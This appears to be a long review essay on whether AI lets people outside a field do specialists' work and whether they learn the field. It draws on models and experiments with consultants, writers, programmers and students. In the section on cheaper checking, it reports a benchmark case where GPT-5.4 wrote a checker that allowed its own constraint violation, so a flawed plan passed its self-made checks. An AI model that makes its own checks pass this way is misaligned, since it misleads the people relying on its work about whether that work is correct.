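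Which side the argument supports depends on which step is weak. An agent can write the Rust for her if writing is the weak step, but better AI-written code hardly helps if the weak step is checking it. Raising the writing step from 0.95 to 1 while checking stays at 0.5 would increase the value only from 0.41 to 0.43.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this kind of production to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among her tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, she has more time for the rest, the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable, and her income can rise. This should benefit Rust specialists if the bottleneck is checking that requires Rust knowledge, but a capable outsider could benefit as much if the bottleneck is deciding what the program should do.

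Kremer also considers tasks done in sequence, where the most skilled workers end up doing the later ones because a mistake there wastes more finished work. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before he did the face and hands. Checking comes late in a software project, so this is a reason to give it to the specialist. The reason is weaker if an agent can easily rewrite whatever a mistake spoils, unless the faulty program has already reached its users.

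### Who gains when AI can work alone

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, reach a conclusion that seems to favour experts, though for a different reason. In their model, each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1 and can solve any problem whose difficulty is below that level. People who get stuck can ask someone more knowledgeable, but this takes up the adviser's time. Less knowledgeable people therefore do the routine work, and more knowledgeable people specialise in the problems that the others can't solve.

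Assistive AI, which can only give advice, benefits the least knowledgeable people most, because it helps them with hard problems without competing with them for routine work. Autonomous AI can also do the routine work, which mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, because they can apply their expertise to the problems it passes on to them. The least knowledgeable lose if the autonomous AI has little knowledge. If it has enough, they gain too, but less than they would from assistive AI.

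Ide and Talamàs point out that the early studies showing the largest gains for the least skilled tested assistive tools, so the result may not carry over to agents. They also cite Berger and colleagues (2024), who found that after the release of ChatGPT, job postings fell for office roles requiring little knowledge and rose for roles requiring a lot.

The prediction about autonomous AI seems to contradict Quispe and Xu's model, in which agents help people who don't know the programming language. But Ide and Talamàs, like Autor and Thompson, rank everyone on a single scale, and a developer with ten years of Python could be near the top and still be an outsider in Rust. Both predictions could hold if agents mostly help able people work outside their own fields.

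The model of Ide and Talamàs also doesn't support the claim that outsiders can't check AI's work, because every problem in it is either solved or visibly unsolved, so nobody has to search for hidden errors. Their prediction reverses if AI knows as much as the most knowledgeable human, in which case the most knowledgeable people lose. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, find that in many cases inequality first falls and then rises as the technology improves, so an early study could easily give the wrong impression of the later trend.

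### Cheaper ways to check

The main reply to the verification argument is that an outsider can test the code instead of reading it. The Python developer can write down what the program should produce for a given input and check whether it does, without knowing any Rust. Software has other advantages too. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that developers can run an agent in an isolated environment, see exactly which lines it changed, and often undo the changes.

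In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 63 percent of developers compared agent-written code with the requirements, which takes mostly general ability. Fifty-six percent inspected the changed lines, which requires knowing the programming language.

Tests cover only part of what a program should do, however, and an agent that misunderstands the task can write tests with the same misunderstanding. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on planning problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had to plan production for a set of printers and fill at least a minimum share of every order. GPT-5.4 allowed orders to be rejected completely, then wrote a checker that allowed the same thing. Its plan left out three orders and passed all of its own checks. Someone who read the instructions carefully could have caught this without knowing much about production planning, but only by checking the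 plan against the instructions rather than the model's tests.

A second AI model might also have caught it. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that independent agents should review agent-written code, with people stepping in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change is risky enough. This works less well if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 10 of 100 programs wrong. A second model that catches 80 percent of the errors leaves 2 faulty programs. If the second model cannot detect 5 of the errors and catches 80 percent of the rest, 6 faulty programs remain. Catalini and colleagues warn that such shared blind spots create false confidence.

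People sometimes stop inspecting what a machine produces. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes how FORTRAN, an early programming language, replaced large amounts of hand-written machine code with automatic translation and gave more people access to programming. But a FORTRAN compiler translates precise instructions by fixed rules, while an AI agent has to interpret requests in ordinary language.

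The outsider can also pay a specialist to review the riskiest parts. If a review costs 2 and reduces the Python developer's own checking cost from 6 to 1, her total checking cost falls to 3 and her threshold with the agent falls to 6.9. It then makes sense for her to take on Rust projects worth between 6.9 and 9. She still depends on someone who knows Rust, but needs much less of that person's time.

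These methods work best where someone can state in advance what a correct answer looks like and test for it quickly. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs and protein folding as examples. Planning problems with written rules and many programs also qualify. Corporate strategy, economic policy and venture capital do not meet this condition, because the results take years to arrive and short-term measures are easy to mistake for success. Research summaries are in between, since checking a citation is easier than judging whether the synthesis is good.

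A field can also contain both kinds of work. Tests may quickly show that a Rust program gives the right output, but not whether it is secure or easy to maintain. Some checks are also easy only for insiders. A laboratory can test a predicted protein structure, but an outsider would need access to the laboratory and help reading the result.

### Where the two cases part

The two cases lead to different expectations on four questions:

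- **Can outsiders with AI match insiders?** If AI supplies the missing knowledge, outsiders should come close wherever checking is cheap. If they still need the knowledge to direct and judge the tool, they should fall further behind as knowledge distance grows.
- **Do they learn the domain?** The delegation model works even if they learn nothing. Cohen and Levinthal's argument suggests that they will learn mainly in fields close to their own, and only if they practise.
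- **Do they in fact move into new domains?** A tool that works in an experiment may change little if people have no reason to leave their field, or if clients and employers won't accept their work. If checking is the obstacle, any moves should be mostly short ones.
- **Does the market pay less for domain knowledge?** It should if outsiders can deliver the same work. It could pay more if the extra work they produce needs specialists to check it.

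## Experiments in which outsiders did specialists' work

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues tested how close outsiders with AI could come to specialists. In the spring of 2024, they gave data science tasks to management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT running GPT-4 and had 15 to 20 minutes of training in how to prompt it. The rest had equally short training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow. The benchmark was the average score of 44 BCG data scientists who did the same tasks without AI.

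Of the 986 consultants who signed up, 573 started and 487 finished. The dropout rate was similar in the two groups, and the main results held up when Wiles and colleagues accounted for dropout. Some of the finishers already had experience related to data science. Twenty-eight percent wrote code at work, and a third had some familiarity with Python.

### Consultants doing data science

Each consultant did two of three tasks, with 90 minutes for each. The coding task was to write Python that cleaned and combined two data files and picked out the five customers with the highest average cost. In the statistics task, consultants had to interpret plots, work out probabilities and find the mistakes in an AI-written plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage. In the prediction task, they were given the results of past international football matches and had to work out how predictable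 each match was, using any method they chose.

The table shows how many percentage points each group fell short of the data scientists. The figures for consultants who had never coded are approximate because they are derived from the paper's regression results.

| Task | All, without ChatGPT | All, with ChatGPT | Never coded, with ChatGPT | Competent coders, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 16 | 5 |
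| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 14 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 34 | 20 |

Wiles and colleagues conclude that consultants with ChatGPT did as well as the data scientists on coding and came close on statistics. The remaining gap was larger on coding than on statistics, but the coding estimate is less precise, so only the gap on statistics can be distinguished from zero.

The coding scores also reflect partial credit. Wiles and colleagues had planned to mark the final answer, a list of five customers, right or wrong, but only five consultants got it right. All five used ChatGPT, and they made up about 3 percent of the ChatGPT users who submitted code. The researchers therefore scored the share of ten necessary steps that each person completed, weighted by difficulty. A client who wanted the list would have had little use for the other answers, so the scores are better evidence of how far people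 got with ChatGPT's help than of whether they could deliver acceptable work.

The consultants also received instructions for handling missing, junk and duplicate data, because the task was meant to test coding separately from knowledge of which cleaning steps to take. A data scientist on a real project would have to choose those steps herself.

The consultants gained least on prediction, the only task for which nobody had set out the steps. ChatGPT improved their scores by 17 points in the main regression (the abstract's figure of 18 matches a robustness check). Consultants who had never coded gained only 9 points, which was not statistically significant, while competent coders gained 27. The difference between the two groups was not significant either, though it may suggest that AI helps most where the user already knows something.

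The prediction benchmark is also unusually strict. Each consultant's score depended on how close her answer came to the nearest data scientist's answer. Each data scientist's answer matches itself exactly, so the benchmark is zero error. Another data scientist who used a different sensible method would also have fallen short, which may explain some of the 26-point gap.

On coding, having ChatGPT mattered far more than being able to code. Consultants who had never coded scored only about 16 points below the data scientists when they had ChatGPT, while competent coders without it scored 56 points below. The consultants who had never coded but had ChatGPT also beat the unaided coders on statistics, by around 7 points. This is strong evidence that even a 2024 chat assistant made it easier for a consultant to get some Python written the same afternoon. It also counts against the assumption in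 Quispe and Xu's model that a chat assistant doesn't help someone who lacks basic knowledge of the programming language.

The BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's research arm, asked whether AI could expand workers' capabilities and called the answer "an unequivocal yes", while warning that employees may lack the knowledge to check their work. The paper concludes more cautiously that consultants with ChatGPT are not interchangeable with data scientists. Once the consultants had to work without ChatGPT, they did no better than the control group on technical questions. They also trusted the tool too much, rating GPT-4's chance of solving four problems it almost never solves 5 to 10 points higher than the control group did.

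### Writers, marketers and programmers at IG

The BCG trial compared outsiders who had AI with insiders who did not. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, also gave AI to some of the insiders, and varied how closely the outsiders' usual work was related to the task. They ran the experiment in 2024 with 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial trading company. Twelve were web analysts, who regularly wrote articles for the company's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who worked in a related field but did not write such articles, and 40 were technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists.

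Participants planned an article, setting out its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. Randomly chosen participants could use IG's own generative AI tool. Graders at IG scored the work from 1 to 5.

Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports average scores for planning. Without AI, the web analysts scored 3.82, the marketers 3.04 and the technologists 3.02. With AI, the web analysts scored 4.12, the marketers 4.18 and the technologists 4.05. The marketers and technologists, who were the outsiders, therefore did better with AI than the web analysts did without it, and about as well as the web analysts did with it.

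The results for writing were different. The web analysts averaged 3.96 with AI and the marketers 3.92, but the technologists scored about 3.4 with or without it. (Harvard Business Review reports 3.38 for the technologists with AI and 3.42 without; Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, reports 3.42 with AI.) Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap a "GenAI wall", and say it depends on both the knowledge distance and the kind of task.

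AI did save time. Rand reports that, on average across all three groups, planning took 23 minutes with AI and 63 without, and writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without. If the technologists saved as much time as everyone else, AI helped them produce articles much faster but no better, and an employer content with a 3.4 would still have gained.

The groups were very small, especially the insiders. If half of each group had AI, the web analysts' average of 3.96 comes from six people. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.6, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between six analysts and thirteen marketers would be about 0.6 points. Even if the marketers were really half a point worse, which is as far behind as the technologists were, the study would probably not have detected it. The gap between marketers and technologists is more reliable, because with thirteen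 and twenty people the margin would be about 0.4. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that the technologists, who were the more distant outsiders, fell behind, but weak evidence that the marketers caught up with the analysts.

Interviews after the experiment suggested a reason for the technologists' low scores. *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that the technologists edited the AI's drafts like technical documentation, cutting the marketing language and the lines inviting readers to act, and making the articles too short to rank well in search engines. One data scientist said of his own edits, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Others, according to Harvard Business Review, simply pasted in what the tool gave them.

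These two habits would have different remedies. A technologist who pastes in a weak draft needs a better model, while one who spoils a good draft needs to leave it alone or know what the graders want. Some of what the graders want could fit on a page of house rules about length and calls to action, which a technologist could learn without a career in marketing. Candelon and Bojinov argue that the missing knowledge is mostly tacit, the kind of judgement about tone and emphasis that people pick up by doing the work. The experiment didn't test whether written guidance would have been enough.

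Knowledge distance also doesn't explain the planning scores very well. Without AI, the marketers planned no better than the technologists, although their field was much closer to the task. Rand reports that McFowland, one of the researchers, thought planning suited technologists because it follows a template. If so, an outsider's success depends on how much of the job someone can write down as a template, and her occupation may be a poor guide to which parts she can do.

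### Technical and commercial staff at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* reports a trial in which participants' tasks were closer to their usual work. Between May and July 2024, 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company, spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned employees from research and development and from commercial roles to work alone or in a pair with one person from each group, and with or without a tool built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o in the July sessions). Human experts who did not know who had used AI then scored the proposals.

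People working alone with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations higher than people working alone without it, a gain at least as large as the 0.24 from working with a human partner. AI therefore seemed to replace some of what a colleague from the other specialty would have contributed.

AI also changed the content of the proposals. Without it, people from research and development tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose marketing ones. When both groups used AI, evaluators gave their proposals similar ratings for how technical they were. The researchers conclude that AI helped people reason beyond their own profession.

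With AI, technical and commercial employees' proposals differed less in their balance of technical and commercial ideas. This is weaker evidence that the employees' reasoning changed, because much of the text was not theirs. A substantial share of those with AI submitted proposals in which more than three-quarters of the sentences came almost unchanged from the tool. If a chemist and a brand manager both submit what GPT-4 wrote, their proposals will be similarly balanced whatever either of them understood. The AI-assisted proposals were also closer to one another in meaning than those written without AI.

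People can also write a balanced proposal without being able to carry it out. The evaluators rated feasibility separately, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the conditions. This is mildly reassuring, since a commercial manager's more technical ideas could easily have been less workable. But the task stopped at an early idea, and nobody had to formulate the detergent or negotiate with a retailer.

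The trial also compared employees who regularly developed new products with those who did so less often. When the less experienced group worked alone, AI raised their scores by 0.32 standard deviations, to the level of pairs that had no AI but included an experienced person. The researchers take this as evidence that AI can substitute for expertise. But the two groups had scored almost the same when working alone without AI (−0.01 and 0.01), so there was no visible gap for AI to close. The experienced group gained slightly more from AI (0.43), though the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the gains really differed.

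Pairs working without AI were better at picking out their best idea. Everyone produced five ideas and chose one to develop. These pairs chose their best about 50 percent of the time, compared with roughly 37 percent for individuals and pairs with AI. Random choice would give 20 percent, so the AI users were still exercising judgement, and their ideas were good enough on average that they still ended up ahead. But choosing among finished-looking options is a large part of the work left to someone who delegates to AI, and AI seems to have made people somewhat worse at it.

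### Trials with agents

People in all three trials used chat assistants. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) instead gave an agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 20 employees of a large technology company. The participants included five designers, five product managers, five software engineers and five data scientists. They had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave, a task that a major software company had used to hire data scientists.

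The data did not record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to create a substitute label. Unless participants directed it otherwise, the agent built this label from the same columns it then used to make predictions. For example, if it labelled everyone with few meetings as a leaver, it could "predict" departures almost perfectly by counting meetings. The resulting notebook looked complete and reported accuracy of about 90 percent or more, but that figure was not evidence that the model could predict who would actually leave. Fifteen participants presented a trained model, and 11 of those models had this flaw.

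Ma and colleagues divided the participants into eight experts and twelve novices by self-reported data science experience. Half of the novices produced a working analysis with example outputs, compared with two of the eight experts, and the novices' notebooks were 14.6 percentage points more complete on average. The experts' notebooks scored somewhat higher on validity, earning 59 percent of the available marks compared with 50 percent for the novices. Two experts realised that their model was circular, but none of the novices did.

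With 20 people, none of these differences is reliable. The pattern still makes sense, because the experts spent more of their half hour breaking the problem down and questioning the agent's choices. With more time, they might well have finished, and real applicants had several days for the task. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that AI can narrow skill differences when time is short and favour experts when it isn't. The same caution applies to the BCG trial, where 90 minutes may have been too short for the consultants' lack of knowledge to affect their results.

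Whether the novices could now do work that had been beyond them depends on what counts as acceptable work. A manager who wanted a quick prototype would have preferred many of the novices' notebooks to the expert's unfinished one. But if she had used the novices' predictions to decide whether to invest in the product, they would have misled her, and the expert's notebook would have been more useful.

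In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with a chatbot. After taking a quiz on web programming, 54 computer science students had 50 minutes to build a web game resembling tic-tac-toe. Some had an agent running GPT-4.1 that edited their files. The others had a chatbot running the same model that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

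Students who did better on the quiz built more accurate games with the chatbot. With the agent, quiz scores made no difference to accuracy, because nearly everyone did well. This matches the contrast between the two kinds of tool in Quispe and Xu's model. However, the chatbot was much weaker than a normal chat assistant, and even the weakest participants were computer science students. An easy task can also hide differences in skill, since nobody can score above the maximum. Students with better quiz scores still understood their code better, whichever tool they used.

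### What the outsider adds

An outsider with AI may do well because she and the tool complement each other, or because the tool would have done well without her. Distinguishing these explanations requires a test of the AI alone, which the trials at BCG, IG and Procter & Gamble did not include.

BCG's data scientists worked with researchers at OpenAI to design tasks in which ChatGPT would be a useful guide but would get every question wrong on its own. Only five consultants reached the right answer in the coding task, and they must therefore have contributed something. The rest earned partial credit, which GPT-4 could also have earned on its own. If GPT-4 alone would have completed most of the ten steps, the typical consultant added little beyond running the code.

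Bojinov, one of the researchers on the IG study, said in an interview with Charter that people who use AI in an area they don't understand "are just performing at the baseline of the model". They may catch a blatant mistake, he said, but generally can't improve the output. The technologists' edits suggest that some ended up below that baseline. If a marketer and a technologist started from equally good drafts, the half-point difference in their scores would reflect how each edited the draft.

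In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several leading models did better than novices without AI on seven of eight benchmarks. They also beat the expert baseline on three of the four benchmarks that had one. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them. The main exception was the short-answer version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across academic fields.

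So an outsider using AI can outperform an expert and still do worse than the AI would alone. Novices answer biology questions better with AI than without it, but the model's own answer is often better still. The results of the randomised study of members of the public assessing medical cases pointed in the same direction.

Experts don't always add much either. *When AI Performs, What Remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human skill, cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which combining people with AI did not guarantee a better result than the two could achieve separately. Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative, so the finding is weak evidence about current tools. Still, it means that outsiders' poor results with AI should not be attributed to their unfamiliarity with the field unless insiders using the same AI did better.

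IG is the only workplace trial to make that comparison across occupations. When both had AI, insiders outscored technologists by a negligible 0.07 points in planning and by more than half a point in writing. This suggests that domain knowledge added little or nothing to AI's planning but a good deal to its writing. In Ma and colleagues' study, the experts' advantage in validity was 9 percentage points, and most of it seems to have come from the few who questioned the agent's method. One expert handed everything to the agent and ran out of time before he could review the result.

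An outsider can also contribute knowledge of the situation, which benchmarks don't measure because their questions include everything needed to answer them. In ordinary work somebody has to supply that context, and it need not be a specialist in the task. The employees at Procter & Gamble knew their business unit's problem, for example, and a consultant knows what her client has asked for. This knowledge is probably the most valuable thing an outsider brings, but none of these experiments measured it separately.

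People's confidence in their work was also not a very reliable guide to its quality, and could be too high or too low depending on the task. In Ma and colleagues' study, participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their output, although it was no better than anyone else's. The biology novices became more confident with AI, and they did improve. At Procter & Gamble, people with AI produced better proposals but were 9 percentage points less likely to expect theirs to rank in the top tenth.

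### Whether the wall still stands

The IG and BCG experiments used tools that were already old by late 2026. The Remote Labor Index gives some idea of how much has changed since. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent.

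The index measures AI with no outsider directing it. In October 2025, a worker who passed on an agent's output unchanged would almost always have delivered worse work than a professional. Thirteen months later, she could have matched or beaten the professional on about two projects in five. If the technologists at IG scored 3.4 mainly because the tool's drafts were poor, a model this much better would probably have moved the wall. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to shift as AI improves.

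It might not disappear, though. If the drafts were good and the technologists spoiled them by editing, a better model would help only those who stopped editing. Repeating the writing task with a current agent, and grading its unedited draft alongside everyone's finished articles, would show which explanation is right. A test of current models would also need new problems in place of the BCG tasks, whose designers chose problems just beyond GPT-4's abilities. An outsider might now get the right answer by pasting in the question, so the result wouldn't measure what she added.

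With a score of 41 percent, the outsider also has to tell the good work from the bad. Suppose an agent completes 100 projects, of which 41 are as good as a professional's and 59 are not. If the outsider delivers all of them, 59 percent of her clients get worse work than a professional would have given them. If she catches and withholds half of the bad ones, she delivers about 70 projects, of which 58 percent are good. A specialist who uses the same agent but catches and withholds nine in ten of the bad ones delivers about 47, of which 87 percent are good.

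The choice of model matters almost as much. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent in Anthropic's comparison, half the score of the best model. If the outsider who catches half of the bad projects used either one, only about 35 percent of the projects she delivered would be good, compared with about 73 percent for the specialist. Better models shrink the specialist's advantage in this example from 38 percentage points to 29. They would eliminate it only if the agent nearly always succeeded or could reliably flag its failed projects for the outsider.

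## Whether people learn the field or only get the work done

An outsider who delivers good work with AI may or may not have learned something about the field. Whether they learned matters most when the tool is unavailable. It also matters when the tool is available. For example, a Python developer who has learned some Rust can check an agent's Rust code with less effort.

### The tutor and the shortcut

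Optimists argue that AI gives everyone a patient tutor. The developer can ask a chat assistant why the borrow checker rejected her program, ask for an explanation in terms of Python, and keep asking for as long as she likes. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites research in which structured human tutoring raised test scores by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. If AI tutoring worked as well, she would learn more from each hour of study and might choose to study more.

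The opposing argument is that people learn a skill mostly by practising it, and AI can do the practice for them. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, draws on psychologists' work on "desirable difficulties". Practice that feels harder, because the learner has to remember something or find her own mistake, often produces longer-lasting learning. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, gives an earlier example from robotic surgery. Once the expert surgeon could control a whole procedure from a console, trainees had less to do, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

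AI may also remove the reason to learn. It pays the developer to learn Rust if

cost of learning < value of her work if she knows Rust − value of her work if she doesn't

where she has AI in both cases. Suppose that learning Rust costs her $24,000 in lost output, and that Rust projects would bring in $40,000 over the next few years. Without AI she can't do any of those projects until she learns, so learning is worth the full $40,000. Now suppose an agent lets her earn $32,000 from Rust projects without knowing the language, and $42,000 if she does know it. Learning is then worth only $10,000. Even if an AI tutor halved the cost of learning to $12,000, she would do better not to bother.

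AI can lower both the value of learning a field and the cost of learning it, so people could end up learning either more or less. Much depends on how much they lose by not knowing the field. If errors she failed to notice kept her earnings without Rust knowledge down to $22,000, learning Rust would be worth $20,000, more than it would cost her with the cheaper tutoring.

People also learn without deciding to, because the work requires it. Contractor and Reyes point out that before AI, even students who cared only about grades had to read and write to get good ones. In their model, a student who lets AI write her essay can no longer improve it through her own work, so she puts less effort into both reading and writing. She also gains less from using AI as a tutor, because understanding the subject no longer improves her essay.

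Employers face a similar choice when they decide whether to give simple work to juniors. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how workers pass on tacit knowledge and finds that competing firms automate more early-career tasks than is best for society. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that today's productivity gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI existed.

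### Trials in which AI users learned little

After the BCG trial, Wiles and colleagues asked the consultants to answer five technical questions without ChatGPT, such as how to filter rows in Python and how likely a coin is to come up heads three times in a row. Consultants who had used ChatGPT in the trial did no better than those who hadn't, even on questions related to the tasks they had just done.

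This is weaker evidence against learning than it sounds. The control group had attempted the same tasks with Google and Stack Overflow, so the result shows only that ChatGPT taught people no more than searching did. It also didn't teach them noticeably less, although the practice argument predicts that it would, because ChatGPT does so much more of the work. The consultants took no such test beforehand, so both groups may have learned a little, or neither may have learned anything. A test of five questions could also easily miss a small difference.

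The consultants didn't learn much about ChatGPT either. Wiles and colleagues expected the consultants to judge its limits better after a session of using it, but the consultants overrated it afterward. Someone who overrates the tool will also underrate the value of learning the field, which makes the incentive problem worse.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an experiment designed to measure learning. The 52 participants had programmed in Python for at least a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

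The AI group averaged about 50 percent on the quiz and the control group about 67 percent. (Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points.) The control group did better at every level of programming experience. The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

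The largest gap was on questions about debugging. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one for participants with AI, and more of their errors involved the concepts that make Trio different. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by resolving these errors. This fits the practice argument well, though the experiment didn't vary the number of errors independently of AI access.

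Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a little, then let it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it debug or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
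| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The twelve people who asked about concepts or wanted the code explained averaged about 69 percent, and the other twelve averaged about 33 percent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more capable or curious ones may have chosen to ask for explanations. The difference therefore doesn't prove that AI is harmless if you ask it for explanations, though people often cite it as evidence and may be right. The explanations also don't seem to have helped much. People who asked for them scored about the same as people without AI and took about as long, 23 minutes, whereas a good tutor should have put them ahead.

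Participants who typed out the assistant's code took longer than those who pasted it but did no better on the quiz, so slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough to make them learn.

### How far one quiz can take us

The experiment lasted about an hour, and professional skill takes months or years to build, so it can't show whether people who rely on AI eventually learn the library. A developer who lets AI write her first Trio program may never understand the library, or she may understand it well by her fiftieth program because she has seen so much working code and had to fix some of it.

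Participants took the quiz immediately after the tasks, so it measured only what they had just learned. The control group's lead could have shrunk within a month if everyone forgot most of what they learned, or grown if solving problems unaided makes knowledge last longer, as the research on desirable difficulties suggests.

The tool was an old chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further. People using the chat assistant had to work out what to ask, and the recordings showed some of them rereading the instructions as they did so. An agent can do the same task from a one-line request. A developer could still ask the agent to explain its work, but she would have less need to.

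The quiz also tested reading, debugging and concepts but not writing code, which Shen and Tamkin left out because AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors. This makes it a fairly good test of the knowledge needed to check AI's work. But it didn't measure how well the two groups would supervise an AI assistant on their next Trio project, which is probably how most of them would work in practice.

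All the participants knew Python well, and most had used a similar library, so they had less to learn than people entering an unfamiliar field usually do. Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that they should have found learning easy, but the half with AI still learned less than the half without it.

### Trials in which some of the gain remained

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides some evidence from ordinary work. It covers customer-support agents who received suggested replies from an AI assistant while chatting with customers. Yao notes that when the assistant went down, agents who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

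The agents appear to have learned something from the AI's suggestions, which drew on data from highly productive agents. New agents therefore saw good examples all day in their own conversations. But new agents also get faster with experience even without AI, and a before-and-after comparison has to allow for that. The agents were also learning their own job, in which the same problems recur, so the result is weaker evidence about outsiders who face an unfamiliar task once.

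The best evidence that AI can teach an unfamiliar subject comes from Contractor and Reyes, who ran a trial with 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write a 500-word essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use AI, and about 70 percent of them did. Everyone then took a test, and a week later took another test and wrote a second essay, all without AI.

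On the first test, students without AI access answered 56.3 percent of the questions correctly, and access raised scores by 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations). A week later, students without access scored 50 percent, and the gain from access was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations). Students with access also wrote better essays in the second session, by 0.24 standard deviations.

The later results are less precise and could have arisen by chance if AI had no effect (p = 0.068 for the test and 0.083 for the essay). On the first test, students with AI access were more likely to break the rules. Excluding students who admitted this reduces the gain on that test from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session a week later, so the smaller gain found then may be more trustworthy.

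Contractor and Reyes compare their results with 14 other randomised experiments in which people had AI while learning and then took a test without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Shen and Tamkin's result is therefore atypical, though many of the other experiments used AI tutors modified to help people learn.

Adults outside universities have benefited from such designs too. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 adults practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The participants did all the communicating, so the AI couldn't do the practice for them.

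Some tutoring produces smaller gains. *One Click Away* reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly assigned students used Khan Academy's online lessons with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach them instead of giving answers. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in mathematics per school year. Because they also used Khan Academy's ordinary exercises, it isn't clear how much the tutor contributed.

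The Middlebury students with and without AI also spent the same time on the task, about 33 minutes. They had to stay in the room either way, so they had little reason to hurry. AI increased how much students learned in a session by roughly a quarter. At that rate, a student who used AI to cut her study time by more than about a fifth would learn less overall.

Many students probably spend less time studying when they can use AI. Fan cites a study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform, which found that students spent less time on the kinds of problems AI could answer after ChatGPT was released. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised tests. So even if AI helps people learn more per hour, they could end up knowing less because they study for fewer hours.

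### Hints, answers and effort

Bastani and colleagues tested whether a tutor's design changes what students learn. Theirs is the most informative of these experiments because they assigned the designs at random. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the set-up. Nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. Some practised with only their textbooks and notes, some with a standard chat interface to GPT-4, and some with a version with safeguards, which gave hints devised by teachers instead of solutions.

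Fan reports that students with the standard version did 48 percent better than the control group on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam without AI. Students with the guarded version did 127 percent better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably different from the control group's.

The safeguards seem to have prevented most of the harm. But the guarded tutor produced no visible gain in the exam, even though it more than doubled students' practice scores, so this is not evidence that it taught them better than a textbook. Assisted work can also be a misleading measure of learning, since a teacher who saw only the practice scores would have ranked both AI groups above the students with textbooks.

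Other experiments mostly support the idea that design affects learning. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments in which researchers steered learners to use the same AI tool in different ways, for instance by having it withhold answers or by asking learners to take notes. In four of them, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher on later tests. The other two found no clear difference. In one of these, written guidance stopped some students from pasting in their questions but didn't improve their exam scores.

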